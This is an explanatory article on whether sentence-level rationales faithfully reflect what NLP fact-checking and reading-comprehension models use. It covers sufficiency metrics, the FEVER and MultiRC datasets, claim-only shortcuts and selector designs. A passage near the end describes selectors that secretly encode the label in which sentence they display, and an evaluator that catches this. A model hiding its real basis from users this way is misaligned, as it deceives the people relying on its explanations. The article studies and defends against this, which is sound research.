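# Faithfulness of sentence-level rationales: what a selected sentence shows about the information a model uses

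## Sentence-level rationales and what it means for one to be faithful

A rationale is the part of an input text that a system gives as the reason for a model's prediction. A sentence-level rationale consists of one or more whole sentences. They are common in automated fact-checking and reading comprehension, where a language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text) reads a query and a document and assigns a label. The query is either a claim to check or a question with a candidate answer. Some systems show the label along with the sentence they identify as the reason for it.

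*Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) gives a typical example in which the claim is that the actress Joan Crawford has had four marriages, the document is a passage about her life, and the correct label is "supports". A good rationale is the sentence "Crawford married four times."

A user can learn little from a label alone about how the model arrived at it. Glockner and colleagues want rationales to separate predictions that are "right for the right reasons" from those that are "right for the wrong reasons". A fact-checking model in *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) labelled 63.7% of claims correctly without seeing any evidence, against 81.2% with all the evidence. The two labels were equally common, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The wording of the claims evidently carried hints, and the labels don't show which correct answers came from those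 hints and which came from the evidence.

Sentences became a common unit for rationales for several reasons. Glockner and colleagues chose them as a compromise, because a segment has to carry enough meaning for the model to solve the task from it, yet be small enough that showing it narrows down the information the model used. Sentences also match the annotations in some of the largest fact-checking datasets, where people recorded their evidence sentence by sentence. *VeriTrail* (2025), which describes a system for catching unsupported statements in generated text, also points out that a person can check a selection of sentences with much less effort than full passages.

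A drawback of sentence-level rationales is that a sentence usually states more than one thing. Glockner and colleagues acknowledge that their method's rationale is faithful as a sentence, but does not show whether all the information in it is relevant to the model.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a program that learns from human-written explanations will tend to produce convincing text whether or not the text matches what the model did.

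In their example of the danger, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives this worry some support, citing studies in which people found language models' explanations persuasive even when the predictions were wrong.

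Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because a person who already understood how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. They also argue that it should not use annotators' correct answers, because the test has to work for the model's mistakes as well as its successes. So when a system picks the same sentence as the annotators, the match is evidence that the rationale is plausible, but it does not show whether the model relied on that sentence.

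Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Researchers had mostly treated it as a yes-or-no property and had refuted one explanation method after another by finding a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg expect researchers to keep finding them, because an explanation loses information by simplifying a complicated process, and for some inputs it will depart from what the model did. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, or even a single input. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering.

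The argument is persuasive for explanations meant to summarise a whole computation, but less so for a narrow claim such as "the model received only this sentence as input when it made its prediction", which engineers can make true through the system's design. Even then, Jacovi and Goldberg want the claim verified before anyone trusts it.

### Faithful to a source document

Work on summarisation also uses the word "faithful", but for a relation between two texts. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call content in a summary unfaithful when it departs from the source document. The instructions for an automatic evaluator in *Averaging Bias* (2026) still use the word this way, counting a summary sentence as faithful only if the source supports every factual claim in it. A sentence that a system copies word for word from a document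 automatically passes that test, but it may have had no effect on the system's prediction. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise distinguishes output that the input supports from an explanation that reflects the reasoning behind a prediction.

The same confusion arises with citations. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on what the model wrote. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, judged roughly one citation in seven unfaithful on questions about Wikipedia text. Wallat and colleagues require a faithful citation to be correct, which makes their definition stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's. A rationale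 is faithful if it is true to how the model reached its prediction, so a rationale for a wrong prediction can also be faithful.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers change the input and watch the prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, put seven datasets with human-marked rationales into one format and proposed two measures to go with them. Both remain common, according to Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Let x be the full text, r the rationale, and p the probability that the model gives to the label it predicted from the full text. Then:

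comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence in its prediction falls when the rationale is removed, and a high value suggests that the rationale mattered. Sufficiency measures how much that confidence falls when the model sees only the rationale, so a low value is better. At zero, the model is as confident with the rationale alone as with the whole text.

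Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "supports" a probability of 0.95 for the Crawford claim from the full document and 0.93 from "Crawford married four times" alone. Sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02, which is very good. If we delete that sentence from the document, the probability might fall only to 0.90, because the next sentence also supports the claim by mentioning that her first three marriages ended in divorce and the last with her husband's death. Comprehensiveness is then 0.05, which looks poor. If deleting both sentences lowers the probability to 0.55, the comprehensiveness of the pair is 0.40. The first sentence scored low because the second provides the same evidence, so the low score doesn't show that the model ignored the first. Glockner and colleagues concentrate on sufficiency because a claim may have several valid rationales and needs only one of them.

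Sufficiency can also be negative. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) show a film review for which a model is more confident of positive sentiment when it reads only "the greatest family-oriented" than when it reads the whole text, because the other words made the model less confident. They therefore prefer to read the score as the impact of the surrounding text. They also found that, over the same tasks, the score was positive overall for BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, and negative overall for the newer ModernBERT. Because the score depends on the model, a single value means little without something to compare it with.

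One result from DeYoung and colleagues shows how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ. On the reading-comprehension dataset MultiRC, they compared random rankings of words with three other rankings. The first used attention weights, the numbers inside the network that set how strongly it draws on each word. The second used gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in the numbers that represent each word. The third used LIME, which alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. They scored each ranking for agreement with human-marked rationales (from 0 to 1) and for comprehensiveness, which they averaged as they removed larger and larger shares of the top-ranked words.

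| Ranking of words | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.244 | 0.036 |
| Gradients | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| LIME | 0.208 | 0.213 |
| Random | 0.186 | 0.029 |

Attention matched human judgments better than LIME did, but removing the words that attention ranked highest changed the prediction hardly more than removing words at random.

These measures have known weaknesses. Sun notes that cutting text can produce inputs unlike any in the model's training data, can remove useful context, and tests only one kind of dependence between rationale and prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg report, without endorsing it, the assumption behind methods that score separate parts of the input, which is that those parts contribute independently. This assumption often fails within a sentence. For example, a date means little without the event it refers to. When the rationale is a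 whole sentence, both formulas give a single score for everything in it.

### The datasets

Three datasets supply much of the evidence on fact-checking and multi-sentence reading.

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered them, for instance by negating them, swapping names or making them more specific. In a separate step, annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough information" (NEI), and recorded the sentences that justified each supported or refuted verdict. Under the guidelines, they were to set aside their own knowledge. For example, "Shakira is Canadian" should be labelled NEI if the only evidence is that she is a Colombian singer, since she could hold two citizenships.

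The ERASER version of FEVER drops the NEI claims and pairs each remaining claim with one document. Glockner and colleagues report that a single sentence is enough for 96,702 of its 97,957 training claims, so the dataset is well suited to studying models that show one sentence. But a model trained on this version has no label for missing evidence, so it has to choose "supports" or "refutes" even after a tester has deleted the decisive fact.

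MultiRC (Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2018, *Looking Beyond the Surface*) has about 6,000 questions on 871 paragraphs of news, fiction, school science and other material. Every question needs information from more than one sentence. To enforce this, Khashabi and colleagues showed crowdworkers each question with one of its evidence sentences at a time, and kept a question only if no single sentence was enough for a majority to answer it. Each question has several answer options, any number of which may be correct. In ERASER, each query is a question joined to one option, labelled true or false. If a model gets such a query right from one selected sentence, it may have used other information as well.

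HoVer extends fact-checking to longer chains of evidence, with 26,171 claims that each need facts from two to four Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers turned existing question-answer pairs into claims, then lengthened some of them by replacing a name with a description taken from another article. The labels are "supported" and "not supported". Jiang and colleagues merged "refuted" with "not enough information" because even trained annotators could not separate them consistently. In a check of 100 examples, a further annotator matched the majority label 63% of the time with three labels and 90% with two.

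### An example: the discovery of uranium-235

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, print a FEVER claim that is short enough to take apart completely:

- Claim: "Uranium-235 was discovered by Arthur Jeffrey Dempster in 2005."
- Evidence: "It was discovered in 1935 by Arthur Jeffrey Dempster."
- Label: REFUTES

The title of the Wikipedia page, "Uranium-235", stands in front of the evidence sentence, so the model can work out what "it" refers to. The sentence itself holds three pieces of information:

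- an event, the discovery
- a date, 1935
- a person, Arthur Jeffrey Dempster

The event and the person match the claim, but the date does not, and a human reader would base the verdict on the conflict between 1935 and 2005.

Suppose a model reads the claim and this one sentence, and answers REFUTES. It may have used all three pieces, matching the event and the person and then comparing the years. It may have reacted to the presence of two different numbers without connecting either to a discovery. Or it may not have used the sentence at all, and relied instead on the date of Dempster's discovery, learned in training, or on something in the wording of the claim. The label and the displayed sentence would be the same in each case, and a sufficiency score of zero would be compatible with all of these explanations.

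## What the selection of a sentence guarantees, and where the guarantee ends

A system's design can remove some of the uncertainty in the uranium example. If the part that predicts the label receives only one sentence of the document, its answer can't have come from the other sentences. Glockner and colleagues built a model with this property in 2020. It uses BERT, which is tiny by current standards, but the same reasoning applies to a model of any size.

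### How the model chooses a sentence and a label

The model splits the document into sentences and tries to solve the task from each one separately. For a query q and a document with sentences s₁ to sₙ, it builds n + 1 inputs:

(q, no sentence), (q, s₁), (q, s₂), …, (q, sₙ)

Glockner and colleagues included the input with no sentence because a model can get some queries right from their wording alone. The same network processes every input and gives each possible label a logit, a raw score that a later step can turn into a probability. Write zᵢ(y) for the logit of label y from input i. The model's confidence in an input is the highest of its logits:

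cᵢ = max over y of zᵢ(y)

The input with the highest confidence becomes the rationale, and the label with the highest logit for that input becomes the prediction, so one network both selects and predicts.

In the basic version, the training data supply the correct label but not the sentence that justifies it, so the network has to learn which sentences are useful. For each input, the loss ℓᵢ measures how badly the network did from that input alone. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, converts the confidences into weights, and training minimises the weighted sum of the losses:

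wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/τ)

total loss = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ

The constant τ, the temperature, controls how evenly the weights spread over the inputs.

Suppose the document about uranium-235 has three sentences, each with the page title in front of it. The logits are invented, τ is 1, and the correct label is REFUTES.

| Input | SUPPORTS logit | REFUTES logit | Confidence | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
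| Claim with no sentence | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Sentence 1, on its share of natural uranium | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Sentence 2, on its discovery in 1935 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Sentence 3, on its half-life | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

The model displays sentence 2 and answers REFUTES. The total loss is only 0.18 because most of the weight falls on the input with the smallest loss. If sentence 1 produced a confident wrong answer, with logits of 3.0 for SUPPORTS and 0.2 for REFUTES, its loss would be 2.86, its weight 0.45, and the total loss 1.35. Training would then push the network to lower its confidence in that sentence, since a discovery date can't be worked out from the share of uranium-235 in natural uranium.

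Glockner and colleagues point out that if training multiplied losses by raw confidences instead of softmax weights, the network could drive the total towards minus infinity by giving every sentence a large negative confidence. Softmax weights add up to 1, so the network has to favour at least one input. A lower temperature puts more weight on the sentence with the highest confidence. In the example, the weight on sentence 2 would be 0.97 at τ = 0.5 and 0.51 at τ = 2.

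The confidence is a logit, not a probability, so a high value does not always mean that the sentence settles the query. A sentence with logits of 4.0 and 3.9 would be selected over sentence 2, even though it would give the two labels probabilities of about 52% and 48%. Training discourages such cases, but the selection rule allows them.

### What the design guarantees

Once a sentence is selected, the label depends only on the query, that sentence and the trained network. Other sentences in the document can affect the result only by changing which sentence is selected. Someone could rewrite sentences 1 and 3 in any way, and the model would still display sentence 2 and answer REFUTES, as long as neither rewritten sentence had a confidence above 3.0. If one of them reached 3.1, it would become the rationale and the label would be based on it.

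The sufficiency score of a selected sentence is therefore always zero. If a tester deletes every other sentence, the model still selects the same one and produces the same logits. This perfect score results from the model's design and is not evidence about what the sentence contains.

To provide this guarantee, the model has to read each sentence without any context, so it can't use an earlier sentence to work out what "it" refers to, for example. Glockner and colleagues recommend always showing users the selected sentence in its surroundings, partly because someone could exploit the missing context to mislead the model. The model also can't weigh one sentence against another. This hardly matters on FEVER, where a document contains evidence for or against a claim but not both. On ERASER's film reviews, which mix praise and criticism, the version trained only on labels classified 60.6% of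 reviews correctly, compared with 90.1% for an ordinary BERT model that read the whole review. Its rationales were just as faithful on the film reviews as on FEVER.

### Designs with separate models

Other designs divide the work between models. *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues, 2019) describes a pipeline for extracting from a report whether a treatment significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it, or made no significant difference. One network examines the sentences one at a time and tags those likely to contain evidence, and an independent network predicts the result from the tagged sentences alone. The tagger learns from passages that doctors marked. DeYoung and colleagues replaced both networks with BERT models, and Glockner and colleagues used that version for comparison.

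Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, removed the need for human marks. Their system, FRESH, has three parts:

- A support model learns the task from whole documents, and a scoring method such as attention or gradients rates the importance of each word to it.
- An extractor keeps the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring continuous stretch.
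- A separate predictor trains and runs on the extracted text alone.

The importance scores don't have to be faithful to the support model, because they only determine which text the predictor receives, and the guarantee concerns the predictor. FRESH lost little accuracy on some tasks. Given about 20% of each MultiRC document, it scored 0.67, compared with 0.68 for a model given the full text. The loss was larger on short film-review sentences, where the score fell from 0.90 to 0.81.

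Critics have questioned whether a text explains a prediction just because it is the predictor's only input. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a selector that internally classifies a whole film review, then passes on the first word if the review is positive and the first two words if it is negative. The predictor could match the selector's accuracy by counting the words. Those words would be its only input, but they would not explain why the review was classified as positive or negative.

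Some evidence suggests that real selections carry signals of this kind. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, trained a classifier to guess a model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. For FRESH on a four-way news topic task, it guessed right 35% of the time, against 25% by chance. The gain was smaller on other tasks, for example 54% against 50% on film reviews. As Jacovi and Goldberg say, nothing in the design prevents the predictor from using the positions, but these results do not prove that it did.

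In the model of Glockner and colleagues, the selection can't carry a hidden message from the other sentences to the predictor, because the model computes each sentence's logits without access to the rest of the document and before it compares the sentences. It selects the sentence that produced the highest logit. By contrast, Jain and colleagues concede that they can't readily say why the extractor in FRESH picked a particular rationale.

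Even so, people may read too much into a displayed sentence. Jacovi and Goldberg note that a user might reasonably assume, among other things, that marked text supports the decision and contains all the information behind it. They argue that systems that select text before predicting can guarantee neither. The second part of this seems too strong for the one-sentence model, since the query and the selected sentence contain all the information used to produce the label. They are right about support, since the model may answer REFUTES only because it detected no match between the sentence and the claim.

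### From the whole sentence to its parts

The guarantee puts an upper limit on the information that the model used. It doesn't set a lower one.

The design ensures that label = f(q, s), where s is the selected sentence. Suppose f begins with a step g that discards most of the sentence, so that f(q, s) = h(q, g(s)). Two sentences that g reduces to the same thing get the same label, however much they differ. The guarantee holds both for this function and for one that depends on every word in s.

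A made-up classifier shows how this could happen with the uranium claim. The claim has six content words: "Uranium-235", "discovered", "Arthur", "Jeffrey", "Dempster" and "2005". The classifier counts how many of them appear in each sentence or its page title, and selects the sentence with the highest count. It answers SUPPORTS if that count is six and REFUTES otherwise.

The discovery sentence contains five of the six, while each of its neighbours contains only the title. The classifier therefore selects the discovery sentence and answers REFUTES. The label is correct, annotators marked the same sentence, and no other sentence affected the label after the selection. Someone who saw "1935" next to REFUTES would naturally assume that the classifier had compared the dates.

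But "1935" did not affect the answer. Without it, the count would still be five and the classifier would still answer REFUTES, although the remaining text would no longer settle the claim. If the sentence were "In 2005 a museum honoured Arthur Jeffrey Dempster, who discovered it", the count would be six and the classifier would answer SUPPORTS, although 2005 is not the date of the discovery.

Lehman and colleagues built a real system that works in much this way, as a baseline for their neural networks. It selects the sentence that shares the most words with the question about the trial, then looks for a p-value, a measure of statistical significance, and compares it with 0.05. If the result seems significant, it counts synonyms of "increase" and "decrease" to decide the direction. In the invented sentence "Infliximab produced a greater decrease in pain than placebo (p = 0.03)," swapping "infliximab"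 and "placebo" reverses the finding, but the rules give "significantly decreased" both times. Anyone can discover this by reading the rules, but a neural network has no such rules to read, and the displayed sentence would look exactly the same.

Glockner and colleagues caution that their rationale "does not indicate whether all information" in it is relevant. They add that even when a model predicts the correct label and selects the correct sentence, it may use only some of the words. Jain and colleagues likewise say that they do not clearly understand how FRESH's predictor uses the text it receives.

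Using smaller units makes the guarantee more precise, but still incomplete. Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2023), in *Atomic Inference for NLI with Generated Facts as Atoms*, break a text into a list of short facts, make a prediction for each, and combine the predictions by fixed rules. The guarantee then applies to single facts, but how the model uses the words inside a fact is still unknown. Rationales made of selected words or phrases have the same limit if they contain more than one word.

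### How the one-sentence model performed

Glockner and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how often a model gets some but not all of the label, the sentences and the reasoning right. They date from the BERT era, so the scores are of historical interest, but few later studies have examined sentence selection so closely. The table gives percentages. A case counts under "label and full rationale" if the model predicted the correct label and selected every sentence of a human-marked rationale.

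| Model | FEVER: label | FEVER: label and full rationale | MultiRC: label | MultiRC: label and full rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT, whole document | 90.2 | – | 67.7 | – |
| Two-model BERT pipeline | 87.8 | 78.1 | 65.0 | 0.0 |
| One sentence, trained on labels | 90.1 | 72.2 | 66.8 | 0.0 |
| One sentence, trained on labels and human marks | 90.7 | 83.9 | 69.1 | 0.0 |
| Up to two sentences, trained on labels | 90.6 | 76.5 | 67.7 | 0.1 |
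| Up to two sentences, trained on labels and human marks | 91.1 | 83.9 | 67.7 | 7.1 |

On FEVER, restricting the model to one sentence barely lowered accuracy, from 90.2% to 90.1%. Some of those correct answers may depend more on the wording of the claims than on the evidence (see the next section).

On MultiRC, the one-sentence models scored zero for full rationales because the questions are meant to need several sentences. Yet they predicted the label about as well as the model that read everything. The best model got both the label and the full rationale right in only 7.1% of cases.

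In one of the three training runs on MultiRC, the labels-only model selected no sentences that humans had marked. It still labelled 61.3% of cases correctly, compared with 57.2% for always choosing the more common label. Its rationales were faithful in the sense that the design guarantees, but they were useless as evidence for the answers.

### Word overlap on MultiRC

To find out what the models were responding to, Glockner and colleagues measured how many content words from the question and from the candidate answer appeared in each selected sentence. When the models predicted "true", the selected sentence usually contained many words from the answer, while words from the question mattered less.

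In one example, the question is what kind of energy position creates, and the candidate answer is "potential". The model trained only on labels selected a sentence containing the phrase "has the potential to move". The model trained on both labels and human marks selected "It comes from the energy created by position", which repeats three content words from the question but does not contain the answer.

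Glockner and colleagues then tested how far overlap alone could go. They scored each sentence by the formula

r = 0.4 × (question words in the sentence) + 1.0 × (answer words in the sentence)

and kept the one with the highest score. A logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical classifiers, then predicted the label from just the two word counts for that sentence. On the test set it reached an F1 score of 58.1. The score runs from 0 to 100 and here averages performance over the two labels. Ordinary BERT reached about 67, and always choosing the commoner label gives 36.3.

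They also sorted the 4,848 test cases by how many of three one-sentence models had solved them.

| Solved by | Cases | F1 of word-overlap regression | F1 of ordinary BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three models | 2,314 | 69.7 | 93.3 |
| Two | 1,114 | 45.2 | 65.7 |
| One | 779 | 37.5 | 43.9 |
| None | 641 | 28.8 | 11.8 |

Ordinary BERT could read the whole document, but it did well on the cases solvable from one sentence and very badly on the rest. This is good evidence that its overall score did not come from combining sentences. Some of this pattern is expected, though, because the one-sentence models are also BERT models with similar training, and similar models tend to make similar mistakes.

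The evidence about overlap is weaker. A sentence that answers a question will normally share words with it, so even a model that selected sentences purely by their meaning would tend to select ones with high overlap. On the easiest cases, the regression scored 69.7, which is higher than any BERT model's score on the full test set, but BERT scored 93.3 on those same cases. The regression's two word counts therefore account for a good part of the performance but leave a large part unexplained. Showing that a model relies on a shared word requires changing that word and observing the effect on the model.

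### Training a model to select human-marked sentences

One possible remedy is to train the selector on sentences that people have marked as evidence. Glockner and colleagues did this by adding a second loss that rewards high confidence in the marked sentences and low confidence in the others. On FEVER, this raised the share of cases with both the correct label and the full rationale from 72.2% to 83.9%. On MultiRC, it made the one-sentence model less likely to fail because of an unlucky start to training.

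However, the second loss also lets a sentence gain weight because it resembles the sentences that annotators mark, whether or not it helps to predict the label. Under the original label-only training, a sentence gains weight only if it helps with that prediction, so Glockner and colleagues regard the rationales from that training as more trustworthy.

Their results on MultiRC support the concern. They compared the best one-sentence model trained only on labels with the best one trained on human marks. When the models correctly predicted "false", humans had marked 36.2% of the sentences the first model selected and 80.3% of those the second selected. For correct predictions of "true", the share rose only from 79.4% to 86.5%. The ceiling on label accuracy barely changed, so selecting more human-marked sentences for "false" did little to improve task performance.

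The reason seems to be that "false" worked as a default. When Glockner and colleagues deleted all the human-marked sentences from the documents and ran ordinary BERT again, it still recognised 81.8% of the false answers but only 28.4% of the true ones. A model that predicts "false" when it finds no support, as the made-up overlap classifier does with REFUTES, doesn't need any particular sentence to get those answers right.

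Glockner and colleagues also analyzed the models that could select up to two sentences. These models encode each sentence separately and merge the results, so the guarantee covers the pair. On MultiRC, the model trained only on labels selected a single sentence in 99.0% of cases, while the model trained on human marks selected two in 51.4%. The analysis took the cases where both models predicted the same label and the model trained on human marks had selected the other model's sentence plus one more. It then tested whether the model trained on human marks would keep its prediction if it had only one of the two sentences.

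| Sentence given to the model | Kept the prediction "true" | Kept the prediction "false" |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence that both models selected | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| The added sentence | 51.3% | 99.5% |

For "true" predictions, the shared sentence was nearly always enough. The added sentence on its own led the model to switch to "false" in almost half the cases. A user would have seen two sentences, both from the input, when the model needed only one. A model's use of a rationale therefore doesn't show that it needs every sentence in it, just as its use of a sentence doesn't show that it needs every fact in that sentence.

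For "false" predictions, Glockner and colleagues conclude that the added sentence was more relevant. The 99.5% figure is doubtful support for this, because if "false" is the default, almost any sentence that lacks the answer would keep the prediction. The 79.4% figure is more informative, because in the remaining 20.6% of cases the shared sentence alone would have led to "true", so the added sentence did change the result. Glockner and colleagues suggest that training on human annotations can make a model select sentences to match the annotators' choices, and that this makes its rationales less faithful.

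Jacovi and Goldberg describe a more troubling case, an invented review whose writer praises a film about the history of Iran but is "disappointed" that it is so short. The model predicts a negative review because of the word "Iran", which was associated with negative reviews in its training data. Annotators would not mark "Iran" as a reason, so a selector trained on their annotations passes on "disappointed" instead, and the prediction looks like an innocent mistake. A sentence-level selector would pass on both words, since they are in the same sentence, but most readers would still assume that "disappointed" was the reason.

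Other studies have found little connection between human marks and how models work. DeYoung and colleagues trained an earlier design that selects words, with and without human marks. On FEVER, the marks raised its agreement with annotators from 0 to 0.234 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score for predicting labels barely moved, from 0.718 to 0.719. *REFER* (2023) describes another system that learns to extract rationales, and varies how many training examples have human marks. Marking half the examples made the rationales about as plausible as marking all of them, but faithfulness showed no clear relationship with the number marked. Kamp and colleagues trained four models on six datasets with an extra loss that steers attention towards human-marked words. This sometimes helped with texts from new domains, but the effect varied with the task and the model.

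More recent work with larger models also finds that correct labels and human-like evidence are only loosely connected. In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used a dataset that asks whether a contract supports, contradicts or does not mention each of 17 statements. They trained a nine-billion-parameter language model on the verdicts alone. Its accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%, and its agreement with the passages marked by humans rose from 0.493 to 0.564. But GPT-5.2, which gave the correct verdict in 80.8% of cases, agreed with the human marks no better than the small model had before training. Across the six systems tested, accuracy and agreement were only weakly related. That result comes from one dataset and a single training run of each method. These models also read the whole contract before writing out their citations, so they lack even the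 sentence-level guarantee, because nothing in the design stops a verdict from depending on a passage that the model did not cite.

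## Testing whether the model uses the selected sentence at all

A date or a name inside a sentence can influence a prediction only if the sentence does. Before testing parts of the uranium sentence, a tester should rule out other ways the model could have reached REFUTES. The wording of the claim might reveal the answer, a selector might infer the label from the rest of the document and convey it through its choice of sentence, or the model might have learned the answer in training. A tester should check for these in that order, because the first check takes the least work and its result helps in interpreting the others.

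### Running the model on the query alone

The first check is to remove the sentence, run the model on the query alone, and compare the result with the original prediction. The one-sentence model of Glockner and colleagues already makes a prediction from the query alone, since one of its inputs contains no sentence. In the invented uranium scores given earlier, REFUTES had a probability of 62% from the claim alone and 98% with the discovery sentence. The label is the same both times, so a tester who compared only labels would wrongly conclude that the sentence had no effect.

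If neither the label nor the probability changes when the sentence is removed, the model probably isn't using it for this query, and testing its parts is pointless. If the label stays the same but the probability drops, the sentence contributes to the prediction, but the label doesn't depend on it. If the label changes, it depends on something in the sentence, but the test doesn't show what.

A model with only two labels may give a default answer when it sees only the query, like the "false" predictions on MultiRC. A REFUTES prediction that stays the same without the selected sentence is therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut than an unchanged SUPPORTS prediction.

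A blank may be unlike anything in the training data, so an alternative is to swap in an unrelated sentence of the same form. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran a language model on each question twice, once with a document that answered it and once with a distractor. They matched the distractor to the original in the type of fact and the length of the names. For "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", a suitable distractor would be a sentence about another country's capital.

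### The claim-only shortcut and symmetric FEVER

On FEVER, a model can often predict a claim's label from its wording alone. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa labelled 61.5% of claims correctly when trained on the claims alone, and 88.9% when trained with the evidence as well. Without the "not enough info" (NEI) claims, the figures were 79.1% and 92.2%. The paper attributes this bias to people having written the claims by deliberately altering sentences, and describes it as worse than the bias in naturally occurring claims.

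These figures show that the hints exist. They do not show that a model with access to the evidence relies on them. Schuster and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, built a test for this, known as symmetric FEVER. For each claim and evidence sentence, they added a second claim and a second sentence that contradict the originals, then combined them in all four ways. Applied to the uranium example, with one sentence that is deliberately false, the method gives:

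| Claim | Sentence | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered by Dempster in 2005 | Discovered in 1935 by Dempster | REFUTES |
| Discovered by Dempster in 2005 | Discovered in 2005 by Dempster | SUPPORTS |
| Discovered by Dempster in 1935 | Discovered in 1935 by Dempster | SUPPORTS |
| Discovered by Dempster in 1935 | Discovered in 2005 by Dempster | REFUTES |

Each claim appears once with each label, so a model that ignores the sentence gets exactly two of the four right. A model that has memorized the real date gets the same score, because it accepts 1935 and rejects 2005 regardless of the sentence.

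The sentence-selecting models of Glockner and colleagues fell from an F1 score of about 90 on ordinary FEVER to between 65 and 68 on the symmetric version. In *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), an ordinary BERT model fell from 85.6% accuracy to 55.1%. If a model either uses the sentence and answers correctly, or relies on the claim alone and is right half the time, a score of 65 to 68 roughly means that it uses the sentence in a third of cases. This probably underestimates the share, since some errors may come from misreading unfamiliar sentences. Even so, the sentence that such a model displays for an ordinary FEVER claim often does not determine the label.

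Training can reduce a model's reliance on the claim alone. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) describes training the main model alongside a second model that sees only the claims, so that the main model gains little from learning the same hints. The better of its two methods raised BERT's accuracy on the symmetric set by 9.8 points. *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (2021) describes a sentence-selecting model trained on tests of its explanations as well as on labels. This training also reduced the model's dependence on the claim or question alone.

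A high score on the symmetric set shows that a model uses the sentence, but not that the model understands it. The made-up classifier that counted shared words would get all four uranium pairs right. It would find every content word of the claim in the second and third pairs, and all but the year in the other two.

### A label hidden in the choice of sentence

The invented film-review selector described earlier signalled its label to the predictor by the number of words it passed on. A selector trained together with a predictor can learn a code like this on its own. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* how this happens and why training can encourage it.

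Their construction is easy to follow with two labels. Take the three-sentence document about uranium-235, in which sentence 1 gives its share of natural uranium, sentence 2 its discovery, and sentence 3 its half-life. The selector reads the claim and all three sentences, and works out from sentence 2 whether the claimed date is right. It then follows a simple code:

- If the claim is true, select sentence 1.
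- If the claim is false, select sentence 3.

The predictor learns to answer SUPPORTS when it receives the sentence on natural uranium and REFUTES when it receives the one on half-life. It receives no other sentence from the document, and its answers are always correct. But the displayed sentence has nothing to do with the date of discovery. The selector does the fact-checking, using a sentence that the user never sees.

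A choice among n sentences can carry up to log₂ n bits. A two-way label needs one bit, so the selector can encode it by which sentence it picks from a document of only two. If the selector may also select nothing, it can signal SUPPORTS that way. Jethani and colleagues prove more generally that when the input fully determines the label and has at least as many pieces as there are labels, joint training with a penalty on the amount of selected input favours selecting at most one piece.

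In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, a system called L2X selected a single pixel from each image, and its predictor named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. One pixel contains almost no information about a digit, but L2X can indicate which of the ten digits it is by choosing the pixel's position.

The query-only test would not detect this. If a tester replaced the half-life sentence with the sentence on natural uranium, the answer would change from REFUTES to SUPPORTS, and the model would seem to depend on the sentence's content.

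Jethani and colleagues therefore use an independent evaluator. They train a separate predictor on randomly chosen pieces of the input, so that the choice of pieces carries no information about the label, and then give it the selections they want to test. On the single pixels chosen by L2X, the evaluator's accuracy was 11.4%, about chance for ten digits. The evaluator also did poorly on L2X's selections from chest X-rays that showed either an enlarged heart or a normal one. It was right 54.0% of the time, compared with 75.0% for L2X's own predictor.

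The random training is essential because a new predictor trained on the selections themselves could learn the code. The predictor in FRESH could do so too, since it trains on the extracted text. But FRESH's extractor is less likely to develop a code, because its training doesn't depend on the predictor's success.

### Defining leakage

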